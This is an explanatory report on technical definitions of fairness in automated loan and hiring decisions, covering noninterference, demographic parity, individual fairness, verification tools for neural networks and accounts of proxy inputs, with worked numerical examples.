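# Fairness as a technical term in automated decision-making

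## Decisions, inputs and protected inputs

A bank uses a computer program to grant or refuse loans. The program takes in an applicant's answers on a form and their credit record, and returns a yes or a no. Employers use similar programs to choose whom to interview, and judges consult them when deciding whom to release before trial. When someone asks whether such a program is fair, computer scientists usually ask the narrower question of whether its decision depends, in some exactly stated sense, on facts such as the applicant's race or sex. Much of the technical literature on fairness consists of rival proposals for what "depends" should mean. The proposals share some notation and elementary probability, and the loan example is enough to introduce nearly all of it.

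### The parts of a loan decision

The program is a decision rule, a procedure that turns facts about a person into a decision or a score. An employee of the bank may have written the rule by hand, or a computer may have learned it by searching the records of past borrowers for patterns that go with repayment. The definitions apply to both kinds. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, write such a rule as

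D = P(G, U)

where P is the program, D is its decision, G is the protected input and U stands for the other inputs.

The protected input, G, is a fact about the person on which the decision ought not to depend. G stands for "group", because its values sort applicants into groups. In the United States, candidates for G include race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the exact list varies from statute to statute, as Stanford University's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* points out. Somebody has to choose what belongs in G, because the notation doesn't determine it. For now, we assume that choice has been made.

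U is everything else the program takes in. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, describe an applicant they call Alice, from a German dataset of 1,000 loan applications that researchers often use. She is 22, married, a skilled employee, and wants 1,567 marks over twelve months to buy a television. She has less than 100 marks in savings, owns a car and a house, and has kept up the payments on her existing credit. If the bank protects only sex, then Alice's sex is G and the rest is U, including her age, which would become part of G if the bank protected age as well. Separating G from U can be awkward in practice. The German dataset records sex and marital status in a single field, with values such as "divorced male", so anyone who wants to protect sex alone must first separate the two.

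The decision D has two values here, 1 for approve and 0 for refuse. Real lenders have more options, such as a longer loan at a lower rate, but Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that researchers often reduce the choice to granting or denying. Many programs reach D by computing a score and then comparing it with a cut-off. Verma and Rubin's program gave Alice an 88% chance of good credit, so a bank with a cut-off below 88% would approve her.

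Writing D = P(G, U) treats the program as a function, so the same inputs always give the same decision. A program that flips coins also fits this form if we count the flips as part of U. In one of Teuber and Beckert's examples, a program approves applicants with a credit score of at least 6 out of 10, but requires at least 8 from applicants aged sixty and over. Here G is age, and an applicant with a score of 7 gets a loan at fifty-five but not at sixty-five. A program that used only the credit score would still have the form P(G, U), but for any given score its decision would be the same for every value of G. This property is called noninterference.

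Y is the later outcome that the bank wants to predict, with a value of 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. Somebody has to define that outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, discuss credit data from the US Federal Reserve in which a person counts as a bad performer after falling 90 days behind on any one account, or after acquiring a public record item or a new account with a collection agency. Under this definition, a borrower who pays in full but a hundred days late is a bad performer.

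A second difficulty with Y, harder to solve by redefining it, is that the bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a model built only from past borrowers can go wrong when the bank applies it to all applicants.

### Independence, and independence given a third thing

Two quantities are statistically independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. Suppose 40 women and 60 men apply for loans, and the bank approves 20 of the women and 30 of the men. Half of all applicants get a loan, half of the women do, and half of the men do. Someone who wants to guess whether a given applicant got a loan gains nothing from knowing the applicant's sex. In symbols, with Pr for probability and a vertical bar for "given",

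Pr(D = 1 | G = woman) = Pr(D = 1 | G = man) = 1/2.

If the bank had approved 10 women and 40 men, the overall approval rate would still be 50%, but the rate would be 25% for women and 67% for men. Decision and sex would then be dependent.

Conditional independence applies the same idea within subgroups of the population. For example, a bank might consider only income when deciding on applications from 100 men and 100 women. It approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 10% of those with low incomes. Sixty of the men and twenty of the women have high incomes.

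| | High income: approved | Low income: approved | All: approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 52 of 100 |
| Women | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 100 |

Overall, approval rates differ sharply by sex, at 52% and 24%. Among people with high incomes they don't differ by sex at all, nor do they among people with low incomes. The decision is therefore independent of sex given income, but not independent of sex overall. Whether that is reassuring depends on whether income is an acceptable basis for lending decisions, which these rates don't show.

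Two independent attributes can also become dependent when only some people are included. In *Independence*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, Yan and Cain (2020) describe a dormitory of 100 students in which 30 get straight A's. Of the 20 who study computer science, 6 get straight A's, which is the same 30%, so grades and subject are independent. Then 44 of the students attend an evening with a computer science professor: all the straight-A students, who go to every such event, and all the computer science students, who come because it is their professor. Among those attending, 68% have straight A's, but only 30% of the computer science students do, so grades and subject are now dependent solely because of who came. A bank's repayment records are also selective, since they include only approved applicants, and a pattern among borrowers may be absent among applicants.

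The income example also shows that decisions can depend on G statistically even when the program does not depend on G as a function. The bank never looked at anyone's sex, so changing the sex on an application and leaving the income alone would not change the chance of approval. The decisions still depend on G statistically because income does. When G and U are independent, a program that ignores G will approve every group at the same rate. Teuber and Beckert assume this independence for the first part of their analysis and acknowledge that the assumption is strong, perhaps too strong. It will seldom hold for the facts that banks collect about people.

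### Base rates and the prediction table

To see how often a program is wrong, we need to know Y for everybody, including the people it would turn away. Suppose the bank runs an expensive trial: for one year it lends to all 1,000 applicants, whatever the program recommends, and records each recommendation. At the end, 800 have repaid and 200 have not.

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. The base rate of repayment among all applicants is 80%. Suppose 600 applicants belong to group A, of whom 540 repaid, and 400 belong to group B, of whom 260 repaid. The base rates are then 90% for group A and 65% for group B. If the base rates were equal, Y would be independent of G.

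A base rate reflects the people and how someone recorded their behaviour, and doesn't depend on the program. The records may be inaccurate. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of immigrant communities that have historically done much of their borrowing outside banks. Those loans don't appear in a formal credit history, so a measure of past repayment built on bank records will understate how reliably such borrowers have paid. Differences in base rates, real or recorded, are important later in this report because they bring several of the formal criteria into conflict.

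Comparing the program's recommendations with what happened gives a table with four cells. "Positive" means a prediction that the applicant will repay, and "true" or "false" means that the prediction was right or wrong.

| | Repaid (Y = 1) | Did not repay (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program would approve (D = 1) | 640 true positives | 60 false positives | 700 |
| Program would refuse (D = 0) | 160 false negatives | 140 true negatives | 300 |
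| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Three rates from this table turn up constantly.

The **false positive rate** is the number of false positives divided by the number of people who lack the outcome. Here 200 people did not repay and the program would have approved 60 of them, so the rate is 60/200, or 30%. In symbols it is Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0).

The **false negative rate** is the number of false negatives divided by the number of people who have the outcome, or Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1). The program would have refused 160 of the 800 people who repaid, or 20%. Creditworthy applicants have most reason to care about this rate.

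**Precision** is the number of true positives divided by the number of positive predictions, here 640/700, or about 91%. It is Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1), the probability that an approved applicant repays.

Each of the two error rates is the fraction of people who behaved a certain way whom the program misclassified, whereas precision is the fraction of positive classifications that were correct. These are easy to confuse. Dividing the 60 false positives by the 700 approvals gives about 9%, which is the false discovery rate (100% minus the precision), not the false positive rate, which was 30%. This mistake occurs even in good reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate with the wrong denominator.

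The meaning of "positive" also depends on what is being predicted. In lending, many analysts predict default, so their positive cases are the people who fail to repay. The program stays the same, but the labels swap. The 160 good borrowers it would refuse become false positives, and the false positive rate is now 160/800, or 20%, which was previously the false negative rate. Precision becomes 140/300, or 47%, so fewer than half of the people refused would have defaulted. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call this reversal a frequent source of confusion. In the loan example, positive will always mean a prediction of repayment. With the risk scores that courts use, positive means a prediction that a person will offend again, so a false positive harms the person who receives it.

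The program is right about 780 people out of 1,000, while a rule that approved everybody would be right about 800. Counting mistakes is not enough to compare them, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences for different parties. A false negative denies a good applicant a loan and loses the bank some interest. A false positive loses the bank much of what it lent. For illustration, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan suppose that a bad loan loses six times what a good loan earns. On that assumption the program earns the bank 640 − 6 × 60 = 280 units, while lending to everybody would lose it 400. The same assumption sets the cut-off at a repayment chance of six in seven, or about 86%, above which the bank expects to profit from a loan. If Alice's 88% is read as her chance of repayment, she narrowly gets the loan for her television. If a default lost the bank slightly more, she would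 be refused, even though her chance of repayment was the same.

### "Fair" as a technical word

"Fair" was an ordinary word, and a disputed one, long before it was a technical one. Researchers on educational testing were already proposing formal criteria for it in the 1960s and 1970s, and the recent interest in machine learning has produced many more. Verma and Rubin list twenty; Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan speak of dozens. (The word also has unrelated technical senses in process scheduling, where it concerns whether every waiting program gets its turn on the processor, and in the theory of dividing goods among several claimants.)

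Most of these criteria state that something must not depend on G. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that the statistical criteria are variations on three conditions: the decision D is independent of G, D is independent of G given the outcome Y, or Y is independent of G given D. Anyone with a table of G, D and Y for enough people can check these conditions without seeing the program. Other criteria concern the program itself or the causes behind its inputs, and checking them requires more than such a table.

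## Decisions that do not change when a protected input changes

The strictest way to keep a decision from depending on a protected input is to forbid any change in the decision when only that input changes. A decision rule P satisfies noninterference if

P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for all g₁, g₂ and u.

Here g₁ and g₂ are any two values of the protected input, and u is any combination of the other inputs. If someone changes only the sex on a loan application, the program must return the same answer. This has to hold for every possible application, including those with combinations of entries that no applicant has ever had.

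### From passwords to protected inputs

The condition comes from computer security. A program that checks passwords takes in a secret, the correct password, and a public input, the user's guess, and shows the user its answer. Security researchers call the flow of information in such a program insecure if two secrets can produce different outputs for the same public input, because an observer could then tell the secrets apart. Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that the same formula expresses non-discrimination if the secret is a person's race, sex or age. Teuber and Beckert worked out the idea in detail, treating G as the secret, and U and the decision as public. If the program satisfies noninterference, someone who already knows an applicant's other inputs learns nothing more about the applicant's group from the decision.

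A single run of the program can't show whether it satisfies noninterference. Suppose it refuses a sixty-five-year-old with a credit score of 7. The program might refuse everyone with that score, or only older applicants. A second run with the same score and an age of fifty-five would distinguish these cases. Computer scientists call conditions like noninterference hyperproperties because they relate several runs to each other, whereas an ordinary property, such as "never lends more than 50,000 marks", concerns one run at a time. A proof of noninterference has to cover every pair of runs that differ only in age, but a single such pair with different answers refutes it.

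Teuber and Beckert illustrate the definition with three small loan programs. Each takes a group number from 0 to 9 and a credit score from 1 to 10.

| Program | Rule | Scores at which the group can change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Group only | Approve everyone outside group 0 | All ten |
| Score only | Approve at 8 or above | None |
| Mixed | Approve at 6 or above, but at 8 or above for groups 6 to 9 | 6 and 7 |

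The mixed program is the one from the previous section, with the group now representing age in decades. Only the score-only program satisfies noninterference. The mixed program fails even though it treats all ages alike at eight of the ten scores.

### Noninterference and equal approval rates

Noninterference concerns individual applications, whereas demographic parity, the subject of the next section, requires each group to have the same approval rate. Teuber and Beckert prove that the first implies the second when G and U are independent. The approval rate for group g is

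Pr(D = 1 | G = g) = Σᵤ Pr(U = u | G = g) × P(g, u),

which adds up the probabilities of all the values of u that lead to approval. Independence makes the first factor the same for every group, and noninterference does the same for the second, so the sums are equal. Without independence the first factor can vary, which is why the bank that considered only income approved more men than women.

The converse fails even when G and U are independent. Let G and U each be 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let the program approve only the combinations (1, 1) and (2, 2). Half of each group gets a loan, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group. Teuber and Beckert's *Formally Verified Algorithmic Fairness using Information-Flow Tools* gives a more realistic example, in which applicants request amounts from 1 to 10. The program grants one sex only amounts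 up to 5 and the other only amounts above 5. If both sexes request each amount equally often, both have a 50% approval rate, so a table of approvals by sex would not reveal the difference in treatment to an auditor.

### Reading an input without being influenced by it

A decision rule satisfies unawareness if it isn't given the protected input. Unawareness guarantees noninterference, since the rule's decisions can't depend on a value it never receives. But a rule can read the protected input and still satisfy noninterference.

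The German government publishes a program that employers can use to calculate how much wage tax to withhold. Because Germany also has a church tax, the program asks for the employee's religion. Religion should affect the church tax but not the wage tax. However, the code runs to about 1,500 lines and reuses many intermediate variables, so a programming error could let religion affect the wage tax too. Testing every case is infeasible because the program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer. Teuber and Beckert instead analysed the versions for 2015 to 2023 with Joana, a tool that traces how information can travel through a program's code. They showed that religion never influences the wage tax, so the wage-tax output satisfies noninterference with respect to religion even though the program takes religion as an input.

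They also constructed a hiring program whose code looks much worse. It subtracts 360 from the score of some applicants because of their sex and race, multiplies, subtracts again for applicants of the other sex, and later adds various amounts back. These steps cancel out, so the score is experience × (experience + college rank), whatever the applicant's sex and race. For example, an applicant with a college rank of 3 and an experience of 2 scores 10 on every path through the code. A theorem prover can establish that the program doesn't discriminate, at least for ranks and experience between 1 and 5, although someone reading the code could easily conclude that it does.

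Deleting a protected field guarantees noninterference, but it can still be useful to prove noninterference for programs that keep the field. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) points out that deletion may not be enough, because other inputs, such as a postcode, can stand in for the missing one. A lender may also have an acceptable use for the protected input in certain cases, which rules out deletion. The paper's method lets an auditor declare the postcode itself to be the protected input and check where the lender's decisions depend on it.

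### Permitted uses and degrees of influence

Even a good password checker breaks noninterference, because the reply "wrong password" rules out one possibility. Security researchers handle this by declassification, which means stating exactly how much of the secret a program may reveal. Beckert and colleagues carry the idea over to loans. A bank might be allowed to use an applicant's age only to check whether

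age + duration of the loan ≤ retirement age.

If the retirement age is 67, applicants aged 40 and 60 who want a five-year loan both pass the check, so the bank must treat them alike if they are otherwise alike. A 65-year-old who wants the same loan fails the check and may get a different decision. Beckert and colleagues recommend deciding on such exceptions before anyone writes the program, and stating them in a form that a tool can compare with the finished code.

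Restricted information flow is a more general version. Someone supplies a classification R that sorts every combination of group and other inputs into classes, and the program must satisfy

if R(g₁, u) = R(g₂, u), then P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u).

For the mixed loan program, R puts applicants aged sixty or over with a score of 6 or 7 in one class and everybody else in another. A sixty-five-year-old and a seventy-five-year-old who both score 7 are in the same class, so they must get the same decision. A fifty-five-year-old with that score is in the other class, so the bank may decide differently. The hypothetical justification is that a borrower close to retirement must be able to afford higher instalments to repay the loan in time. Teuber and Beckert take no position on whether that is morally or legally sound. R is useful because it makes the exception explicit, so an auditor can dispute it.

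They also originally claimed that restricted information flow ensures equal approval rates within each class. That is false, and they have since withdrawn the claim in a corrigendum, where they tell readers to disregard the whole section on restricted flow. The mixed program is a counterexample. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10 at every age. In the "everybody else" class, applicants under sixty can have any of the ten scores, and the program approves five of them, or 50%. Applicants over sixty in that class can have only the scores 1 to 5 and 8 to 10, and the program approves three of those eight, or 37.5%. Age and score were independent among all applicants, but sorting people into classes made age and score dependent, as attendance at the professor's evening did for grades and subjects.

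Marco Favier's counterexample in the corrigendum is more drastic. It has two groups, A and B, and one other input that is either true or false. R puts (A, true) and (B, false) in one class, and (A, false) and (B, true) in another. Two people from different groups with the same other input therefore never share a class, so the requirement never applies to anyone. The program approves every member of A and refuses every member of B, yet it satisfies restricted information flow. The definition still states precisely which pairs of people must get the same decision, but a badly chosen R can leave no such pairs.

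Instead of listing exceptions, an auditor can measure how much influence the protected input has. The corrigendum leaves this part of Teuber and Beckert's work untouched. For programs that approve or refuse, they define the fairness spread as

S = Σᵤ Pr(U = u) × (highest approval probability of any group at u − lowest approval probability of any group at u).

If the program is deterministic, S is the share of applicants whose decision would change if they belonged to some other group and their other inputs stayed the same. The score-only program has a spread of 0 and the group-only program a spread of 1. The mixed program has a spread of 0.2 because group affects the decision at two of the ten scores. Its spread would be 0.3 if 30% of applicants had one of those two scores. The program that grants small loans to one sex and large loans to the other has a spread of 1, although its approval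 rates are equal.

The spread derives from a security measure, the chance that an attacker who has watched the program can guess the secret in one try. If three passwords are equally likely, an attacker who tries one has a 1/3 chance of hitting the right one and otherwise picks between the remaining two, which gives 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This measure is misleading when applied directly to fairness, because if 98% of people belong to one group, an attacker can guess the group almost every time, however the program behaves. Teuber and Beckert therefore calculate the spread as if all groups were equally large, and they prove that it doesn't depend on the groups' real sizes. This suits the view that discrimination against a small minority is as bad as discrimination against a large one. For example, the group-only program has a spread of 1 whether group 0 contains half of all applicants or one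 in a thousand.

### Proving and testing the property

The tools from computer security work well for handwritten programs. Joana can handle about 100,000 lines of Java. KeY, an interactive theorem prover, finds part of a proof automatically, and the user must complete the rest. Neither needs data about applicants, because both analyze the code. Programs learned from data are harder to analyze, and in 2022 Beckert and colleagues considered them mostly out of reach of these methods.

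Testing is the quickest alternative. *Themis*, a tool that Galhotra and colleagues (2017) describe in *Fairness Testing*, generates random inputs, changes the protected input and records how often the decision changes. They found that discrimination was common in software, even when the designers had made fairness an explicit goal. Later tools direct their search more, for instance towards applicants similar to those for whom they have already found a violation. However long a test runs, failing to find a violating pair does not prove that none exists.

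*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) combines searching with proof. Its method joins two copies of the program into a doubled program. Both copies receive the same u, each receives its own value of G, and the doubled program outputs 1 if the copies disagree. The original program satisfies noninterference exactly when the doubled program never outputs 1, so the tool can check single runs of the doubled program instead of pairs of runs of the original. It works through the possible paths of the doubled program and checks each one with an automated solver. If it checks every path and finds no disagreement, it has proved noninterference. In practice, the number of paths grows and the solver is slow, so many of the tool's reported runs are inconclusive.

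### Certifying neural networks

The programs tested were neural networks, which compute a decision by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron usually computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using weights learned from training data, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Because each neuron can be on (positive) or off (zero), a network with 80 neurons has up to 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) patterns of activity, and an exact analysis may have to consider a great many of them.

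Urban and colleagues built *Libra*, one of the first tools for checking this property, which they call causal fairness and other researchers call dependency fairness. In principle, the method works backwards from each decision to the inputs that lead to it. Suppose a network refuses people over sixty who ask for more than 10,000 euros and approves everyone else. Ignoring age, the refused amounts are those above 10,000, and the approved amounts include any sum, since younger people can borrow as much as they ask for. The two sets overlap above 10,000, which is where age makes a difference. To limit the number of patterns of neurons being on or off that it must examine, *Libra* first splits the possible inputs into regions in which most neurons are fixed as one or the other. It covered all possible inputs of a network with 10 hidden neurons in about an hour. For a network with 80, it had covered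 about 61% after ten and a half hours.

In one experiment, Urban and colleagues altered German credit data so that no two records that differed only in age had different outcomes, then trained networks on it. In the median network, inputs with loans above 1,000 euros for which age could still change the decision made up 6.7% of all possible inputs. After they deliberately added bias against applicants over sixty, the figure rose to 23.4%. The tool therefore detected the added bias, but it also found violations in networks trained on data that had none.

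*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) handles much larger networks by working forwards through them with ranges of values. Its example is a small hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex and zero to five years of experience, and accepts anyone whose output is above zero. The 60 possible applicants form 30 pairs that differ only in sex. For the group with interview scores of 4 and 5, the tool calculates that the output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. Both ranges are above zero, so the network accepts everyone in the group, and the tool certifies 12 of the 30 pairs at once. Where a group's ranges straddle zero, the tool splits the group and recalculates. It can't certify every pair, because the network accepts a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects an otherwise identical man.

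On a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and only six inputs, which predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, the tool took 101 seconds to certify 97.6% of possible inputs, and it proved that the protected input changes the decision for the remaining 2.4%. On a network with 128 neurons and 13 inputs, which predicted income, it certified 19% and left almost all the rest undecided, partly because it stops dividing a region after enough splits if it has found a violation there. The difficulty therefore depends on more than the number of neurons. The percentages are shares of all possible inputs, weighted equally, so the shares among real people could be higher or lower.

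Kim and colleagues found violations in all 32 networks they examined. An earlier tool had checked 25 of these, and Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that it found violations in 19, left six undecided and verified none. Ordinary training evidently doesn't produce noninterference in networks that receive the protected input, and much of the recent work tries to build the property in. A network whose weights are all zero satisfies noninterference because it gives everyone the same answer, though this also makes it useless. Zhang and Sun start with very small random weights, use a verifier to confirm that the network satisfies noninterference, and then train it by steps that they prove preserve the property, so the finished network needs no further check.

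*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing networks that are already trained. The method starts with a set of applicants for whom a network violates the condition, and adjusts the weights until there is a proof that no violation remains among those applicants and everyone similar to them. Across the full range of possible inputs, the improvement is measured rather than proven, and averages 93%, compared with 73% for the best earlier method.

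### From identical people to similar people

Noninterference constrains only pairs of people who are alike in everything except G. A program that approved even credit scores and refused odd ones would satisfy it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a wider condition, individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose at hand must receive similar decisions. Their decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and a distance measure d expresses how different two people are for the task, from 0 to 1. The condition is

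D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y,

where D is the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D is simply the difference between the two people's chances of approval. If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. A bound of this kind is called a Lipschitz condition. Later authors often multiply the right-hand side by a constant L, as *FairExpand* (2025) does, so that L = 2 would allow gaps twice as large.

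Noninterference is a special case. If people who differ only in G are at distance zero, they must have the same chance of each decision, and a deterministic rule must give them the same decision. Researchers who verify neural networks often use "individual fairness" for this special case alone, taking "similar" to mean "identical apart from the protected input". Kim and colleagues do so, and also call the property a form of counterfactual fairness without probabilities, although "counterfactual fairness" usually implies a causal model of how G affects U.

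An ordinary lending rule can fail the wider condition. With a cut-off at 6, applicants who score 5 and 6 get opposite decisions, so D is 1. The rule fails unless the distance measure puts those two applicants as far apart as any two people can be. If distance is the difference in scores divided by ten, a rule that approves a score of s with probability s/10 passes. Individual fairness thus favours gradual changes in treatment, which for a yes-or-no decision means a lottery.

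Ma and colleagues also consider a relaxed condition that drops the lottery but keeps the tolerance for small differences. Under this condition, two people must get the same decision if they differ in G and differ only slightly in the other inputs. A useful program can't satisfy it everywhere. Suppose the tolerance is one point of credit score. A man with a 5 must then get the same decision as a woman with a 6, she must get the same decision as a man with a 7, and so on up the scale until everybody gets the same decision. The condition can still hold around selected applicants, which is where Ma and colleagues prove it.

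How strict individual fairness is depends on its distance measure, d. If d puts every two people at distance 1, any rule passes, and if it puts everyone at distance 0, only a rule that treats everyone identically does. A measure that counts sex as a relevant difference permits decisions that depend on sex. Dwork and colleagues assume that a suitable measure is available, but their mathematics does not determine who should supply it.

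## Equal approval rates and inputs that stand in for protected ones

A bank receives 1,000 loan applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. It approves everyone whose income is above a threshold and refuses everyone else.

| | Above the threshold: approved | Below the threshold: refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Group B | 300 | 700 | 30% |

The program never reads an applicant's group, so it satisfies noninterference. Yet members of group A get loans twice as often as members of group B. The whole gap comes from the difference in incomes, and noninterference does not restrict how the other inputs are distributed.

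### Demographic parity

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is a condition on the decisions themselves. It requires D to be independent of G:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B).

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the example of a lender that approves 70% of mortgage applicants regardless of gender or race. An auditor can check for equal approval rates using only a list of decisions and groups, without knowing who repaid.

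The bank in the table approves 900 of its 2,000 applicants, or 45%. To equalise the rates without changing the number of loans, it must approve 450 people in each group. That means refusing 150 members of A with incomes above the threshold and approving 150 members of B with incomes below it. The simplest method is to raise the threshold for A and lower it for B. This breaks noninterference, because each of those 300 people would have received the opposite decision as a member of the other group.

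Suppose the bank wants equal rates from a program that still ignores the group and knows only whether an income is above the threshold. Let the program approve people above it with probability p and people below it with probability q. Equal rates then require

0.6p + 0.4q = 0.3p + 0.7q,

which holds only if p = q. High and low earners must have the same chance of a loan, as they would in a lottery that approved 45% of everybody. With only this information, the bank can equalise the rates by reading the group or by ignoring income, and in no other way. A bank with more inputs has more options. It could, for instance, give weight to something that is more common in group B, although it would then be choosing that input for its connection with the group.

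Demographic parity requires equal approval rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be. The bank could comply by approving 60% of both groups, 30% of both, or nobody.

Real approval rates seldom match exactly, so researchers measure the gap. In a 2015 blog post, the mathematician Jeremy Kun defines the bias of a rule as the difference between two groups' rates, and counts parity as achieved if that difference is smaller than a chosen tolerance. In US census data, the share of men who earned at least $50,000 was 19.6 percentage points higher than the share of women. Kun then tried a deliberately silly rule that predicts a high income only for people whose country of origin is India. The gap between men and women fell to 0.3 points, which Kun read as no significant bias. But the rule selected only 0.3% of people. Since the gap was as large as the overall rate, the rule must have selected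 men at least about twice as often as women. The four-fifths rule that US employment regulators apply would detect this disparity, because it uses the ratio of the rates.

### Permitted inputs

A lender may object that it has good reason to consider income. Conditional demographic parity allows for this by comparing only people who are alike in a set of permitted inputs, T:

Pr(D = 1 | G = A, T = t) = Pr(D = 1 | G = B, T = t) for every t.

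If T is whether an applicant's income is above the threshold, the bank approves everyone above it and no one below it, in both groups. The rule that missed demographic parity by 30 points now meets the conditional version exactly, only because someone put income on the permitted list.

A contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed such a condition, under which race should have no further effect on a lending decision once the lender has taken account of income and other permitted variables. The contributor was responding to research that aimed at plain demographic parity, and thought it a mistake to discard information about income just because income correlates with race. The proposal was meant to let a company show that a program too complicated to inspect was unbiased. Deciding which inputs to permit would be mainly a social, legal or public-relations matter, since a bank can assess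 income without scandal but might cause one by assessing eye colour.

The same contributor conceded that the condition rules out almost nothing if there are many permitted inputs and the program uses them in non-linear ways. A deterministic program that reads only permitted inputs always passes, because everyone with the same t gets the same decision. The condition therefore becomes less strict as the list of permitted inputs grows, and a program can identify a person's group by combining inputs that are harmless individually.

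Suppose, as an artificial example, that half of group A are salaried tenants and half are self-employed homeowners, while half of group B are salaried homeowners and half are self-employed tenants. Neither housing nor employment alone gives any information about an applicant's group, so a program that awarded points for each separately would give the two groups the same average score. A non-linear program can respond to the combination and approve only salaried tenants and self-employed homeowners. It would then approve all of A and refuse all of B. If housing and employment were both permitted, it would still pass the condition, because no member of A matches any member of B on both inputs and there is nobody to compare. Favier's counterexample to restricted information flow works in the same way.

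### How a program recovers an input it was never given

Learned programs can find such combinations without anyone intending it. Suppose the base rate of repayment is 90% in group A and 65% in group B, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the other inputs are related to repayment only through their connection with the group. The most accurate prediction for an applicant with inputs u is then

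Pr(Y = 1 | U = u) = 0.65 + 0.25 × Pr(G = A | U = u).

A program that predicts repayment as well as possible has therefore learned to estimate the applicant's group, although nobody gave it the group or asked it for an estimate. It gives a score of 89% to an applicant whose inputs make membership of A 95% likely, and 66% to one whose inputs make it 5% likely. With a cut-off of 86%, only the first gets a loan. In real data, inputs such as income also help predict repayment independently of group. But if knowing the group would still improve the prediction, a learning procedure that isn't given the group becomes more accurate by estimating it from the other inputs.

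A protected trait can be reconstructed very accurately from other inputs. *Classification* uses the example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly more common among women in the United States. One visit reveals little about a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed measurements. The best guess of someone's group is right 54% of the time with one measurement, 69% with 25, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. Real clues overlap, so accuracy would grow more slowly, but companies often have far more than 400 clues.

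Facebook offers advertisers a tool that finds users who resemble an existing audience. According to lecture slides by Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), Facebook removed age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and ZIP code from the tool's inputs, and the resulting audiences hardly changed. *Big Data and Discrimination*, an essay in a University of Chicago law journal, reports a simulation with real mortgage data in which restricting the inputs could have little effect on disparities and could even widen the gaps in price. This might happen if, for example, members of one group often borrow outside banks, so that a short credit history is a weaker sign of risk for them than for others. A program that has group membership as an input can learn this difference, but without that input it will penalise every short history alike.

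Since deleting the protected field isn't enough, some methods try to remove the information about it from the rest of the data. Stanford AI Lab's *Controllable Fairness* describes programs that translate each person's data into a new representation, which should keep as much useful information as possible but little about the protected input. If the representation contains no information about the group, any decision computed from it alone satisfies demographic parity. DeDeo (2014), in *Wrong side of the tracks*, instead uses information theory to degrade the predictions just enough that they no longer correlate with the protected input.

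These methods lose more accuracy when the useful information is more closely tied to the group. In the 60/30 example, two-thirds of the people above the income threshold belong to A, compared with 36% of those below it. Which side of the threshold someone is on is therefore evidence about their group, and a program without any such evidence couldn't use the threshold.

### What makes an input a proxy

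Almost everything a lender might ask about correlates with race or sex to some degree, so a ban on every correlated input would leave lenders very little information to base decisions on. A narrower ban has to specify which inputs count as proxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares four accounts of what makes an input a proxy.

One account treats an input as a proxy for a protected trait whenever the two are strongly correlated. But the strength of the association can depend on which one is used to predict the other. If a hiring program marks down graduates of five women's colleges, nearly everyone it marks down is a woman, but most women went to other colleges and are not penalized. The US Supreme Court faced a similar asymmetry in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a preference for veterans in civil service jobs. Almost all veterans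 were men, but many non-veterans were men too, which was part of the Court's reason for declining to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex.

On another account, an input is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected input. Suppose graduates of the five colleges had done badly as software engineers at a company only because women in general had done badly there. Knowing a candidate's college would then not improve the company's prediction if it already knew the candidate's sex. This account is attractive because a ban on using sex would achieve little if employers could use inputs that are useful only because they reveal sex.

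On the causal account, an input is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination or injustice against the protected group. On the intent account, an input is a proxy if someone deliberately uses it to select for or against the group. The Court also decided *Feeney* on intent, finding no evidence that the state's lawmakers had favoured veterans in order to keep women out.

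The accounts give different verdicts on three inputs that writers often discuss.

| | Postcode, in lending | The first name Jamila, in lending | Distance to a rival's store, in pricing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong correlation | Yes, with race | Perhaps, but in one direction only | Some, with income |
| Predicts only through the group | No | Probably, if it predicts at all | No |
| Link due to past injustice | Yes | Doubtful | Unclear |
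| Deliberate use | Depends on the lender | Depends on the lender | Apparently not |

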